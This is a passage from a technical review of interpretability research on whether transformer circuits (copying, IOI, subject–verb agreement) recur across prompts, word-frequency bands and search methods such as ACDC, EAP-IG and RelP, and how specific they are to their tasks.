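*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a circuit recurs when the task stays fixed and the words change. The task is again to copy the token that followed a repeated sequence. The researchers drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the models' training text, and used a mixture as a fifth condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with fresh words and prompts each run, which gave 75 circuits.

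The next table compares the circuits' structure with their performance. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number in either one.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
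| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Repeating the search with new words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band. But on average, a circuit worked nearly as well on other bands as on its own. In the four larger models, keeping only the edges found under all five conditions reduced accuracy, and keeping all those found under at least three recovered at least 99% of the loss.

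ACDC probably keeps different edges each time because many are close to its threshold. Of the edges found under only one condition, 87–93% appeared in just one of that condition's three runs. These edges also tended to fall near or outside the cut-off when the researchers ranked edges with EAP-IG instead. If the model has several routes for the same information, small differences between prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps.

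The paper also reports a "transfer efficiency" of 81–97%, which it describes as the share of the benefit from band-specific edges that carries over to other bands. However, the reported benefit equals the entire gap in accuracy between the shared core and the full circuit, and the paper says elsewhere that edges found under only one condition add almost nothing. The measure therefore probably includes every edge outside the core, even those that several bands share, which makes the high transfer less surprising.

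Accuracy also depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words had 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with common words had only 72% accuracy on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. That may be right, but the difference still means the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

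### Checking that the computation is the same

The researchers also swapped the models' residual streams at the final position between prompts, both within a band and across bands. After a swap, the four larger models gave the answer to the prompt that supplied the residual stream at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between the two kinds of swap. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have found the answer. These results show that the models represent the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but they reveal less about how earlier layers find it.

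Similar accuracy could also mean that the tests are too weak to detect real differences. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Six of the ten models learned both rules and used separate groups of components for them, which the researchers confirmed by ablation before searching for circuits. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

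A second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, gave results similar to those for the copying task. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs on the same band, and they transferred well.

The choice of ablation leaves more doubt. With counterfactual ablation, circuits had a small advantage on their own band. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats this as a side effect of the ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduces the circuits' accuracy to near zero in the three largest models, leaving little room for any advantage to appear. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 percentage points, larger than with counterfactual ablation but too variable to be statistically significant.

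### Why another study found little agreement

Mahale's IOI circuits got the same prompts right hardly more often than chance would predict, but he varied the search settings on purpose, and many of his circuits did little better than guessing. His results show how much researchers' choices can change a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested what happens in Pythia models when only the words change. It used the same algorithm and ablation throughout and the same threshold for all of a model's circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

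The results on individual prompts are more compatible than they first appear. In the four larger Pythia models, two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. Circuits with accuracies of 88–96% would match in this way on about 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so by this measure the Pythia circuits may not agree beyond chance either. The circuits are usually right, but there is no sign that they fail on the same prompts, which one might expect if they were a single mechanism.

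The wording of a prompt may matter more than how common its words are. Franco and colleagues (2026) traced IOI circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes their circuits as falling into families that corresponded to different templates. It also describes how the same name mover could carry entirely different internal signals in different templates while keeping its general role. Finding a head in two circuits therefore doesn't show that it does the same computation in both.

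Their method follows information through the attention heads in a single forward pass, without ablation, and they didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on another. So we don't know whether the families are separate mechanisms or different selections from a largely shared one, as the circuits in the Pythia models are.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit that recurs on every prompt may still be one that the model uses for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. They used five models of about two to four billion parameters, and built the circuits as follows:

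1. Score every component on each of 1,000 prompts, using either EAP-IG or RelP.
2. For each prompt, keep the 10% of components with the highest scores.
3. Define the task's circuit as the components kept on at least half of the prompts.

They then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons. To measure how consistently a task uses the same parts, they calculated the average share of each prompt's circuit that also appears in the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

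$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

A gap of zero means that ablating the task's own circuit does no more damage than ablating another task's circuit. The gaps in the table are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Units and method | Median share that recurs | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
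| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts but are barely specific to their task. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. Mean ablation gave the same contrast as zero ablation, so the choice of zero ablation doesn't explain it. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops from ablating circuits of heads and MLP blocks had a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods.

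Some results differed from the averages. RelP's component circuits had a gap of about 13 points in both Gemma models but close to zero in the other three. On IOI, ablating the neuron circuit didn't lower accuracy at all, so that circuit was neither specific nor necessary.

### Shared MLP blocks

Many of the component circuits could hardly have been specific to one task. In the Gemma models, an average EAP-IG circuit for one prompt contained 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and removing nearly every MLP block would hurt performance on almost any task. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the MLP blocks intact, so the result doesn't show that their 26 attention heads would be just as unspecific.

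The Llama and Qwen circuits had a larger share of attention heads, but their EAP-IG gaps were still only −0.6 to 2.7 points. Li and Subramani also separated the components shared by two tasks' circuits from those in only one. Ablating the shared components usually did the most damage. Ablating a task's exclusive components usually hurt other tasks at least as much as its own, so the shared MLP blocks can't fully explain the small gaps. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

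In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the shared components are general-purpose.

Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Medium also took part in a task about coloured objects. They took this to mean that the tasks share an algorithm. But overlap alone doesn't establish that, because the shared heads might be ones that every task needs. Researchers would also have to test whether the model still performs unrelated tasks well when those heads are ablated.

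### Disagreement between search methods

For the same task, the two scoring methods found component circuits with an overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For neurons, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.16.

RelP and EAP-IG can be expected to disagree somewhat. RelP can miss components that act through a later head's queries or keys. Li and Subramani also set it up for denoising, which can find different components from noising, while EAP-IG averages over the path between the two prompts. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that the model has two mechanisms, but a researcher who runs only one method can't know which parts of the circuit depend on the choice of method.

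In the Pythia experiments, EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of the same size also matched only partly, with overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60. They differed partly because the EAP-IG circuits were worse, needing 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as the ACDC circuits to reach half of the full model's accuracy.

### What researchers could report instead

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This is reasonable when the runs differ mainly because of noise. In the copying task, keeping those edges raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But repeating the search takes a lot of compute, since finding the original 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

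Reporting only what the circuits have in common also fails when a model really has alternative circuits for a task. The two smallest circuits in the OR example share nothing, so the report would be empty. The shrinking intersection of Chen and colleagues' circuits suggests the same problem in GPT-2. In such cases, researchers need to report the alternatives themselves, or at least a representative selection. They could also say which edges appear in every circuit and which can replace one another.

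Using smaller units makes circuits more specific, but a fixed list of units may then fail to describe the whole task. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and had a tenth as many units. Features recurred somewhat more often than neurons, at 17% compared with 9%, but much less often than whole components.

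The results for IOI suggest why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the highest-scoring features for each individual prompt greatly lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the template, while the features that select the name change from prompt to prompt. One would expect this if the model has separate features for different names. The prompts may still share a procedure, but describing it would mean specifying each feature's role instead of listing the same features every time. Li and Subramani suggest allowing circuits to vary with the input.

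A circuit may not need to be specific to one task. A model might solve many tasks with the same operations, such as retrieving a word from earlier in the text, and this reuse could help it generalise. The shared components would then be worth studying in their own right. However, changing a shared component to remove one behaviour could damage many others.

The most cautious claim is that a circuit is sufficient for certain prompts under a stated ablation. This is compatible with everything above, but the three-edge IOI circuit shows how little it can mean. The claim is more informative if the circuit also predicts how the full model behaves when researchers ablate parts of the model. In the OR example, that test rules out both one-component circuits.
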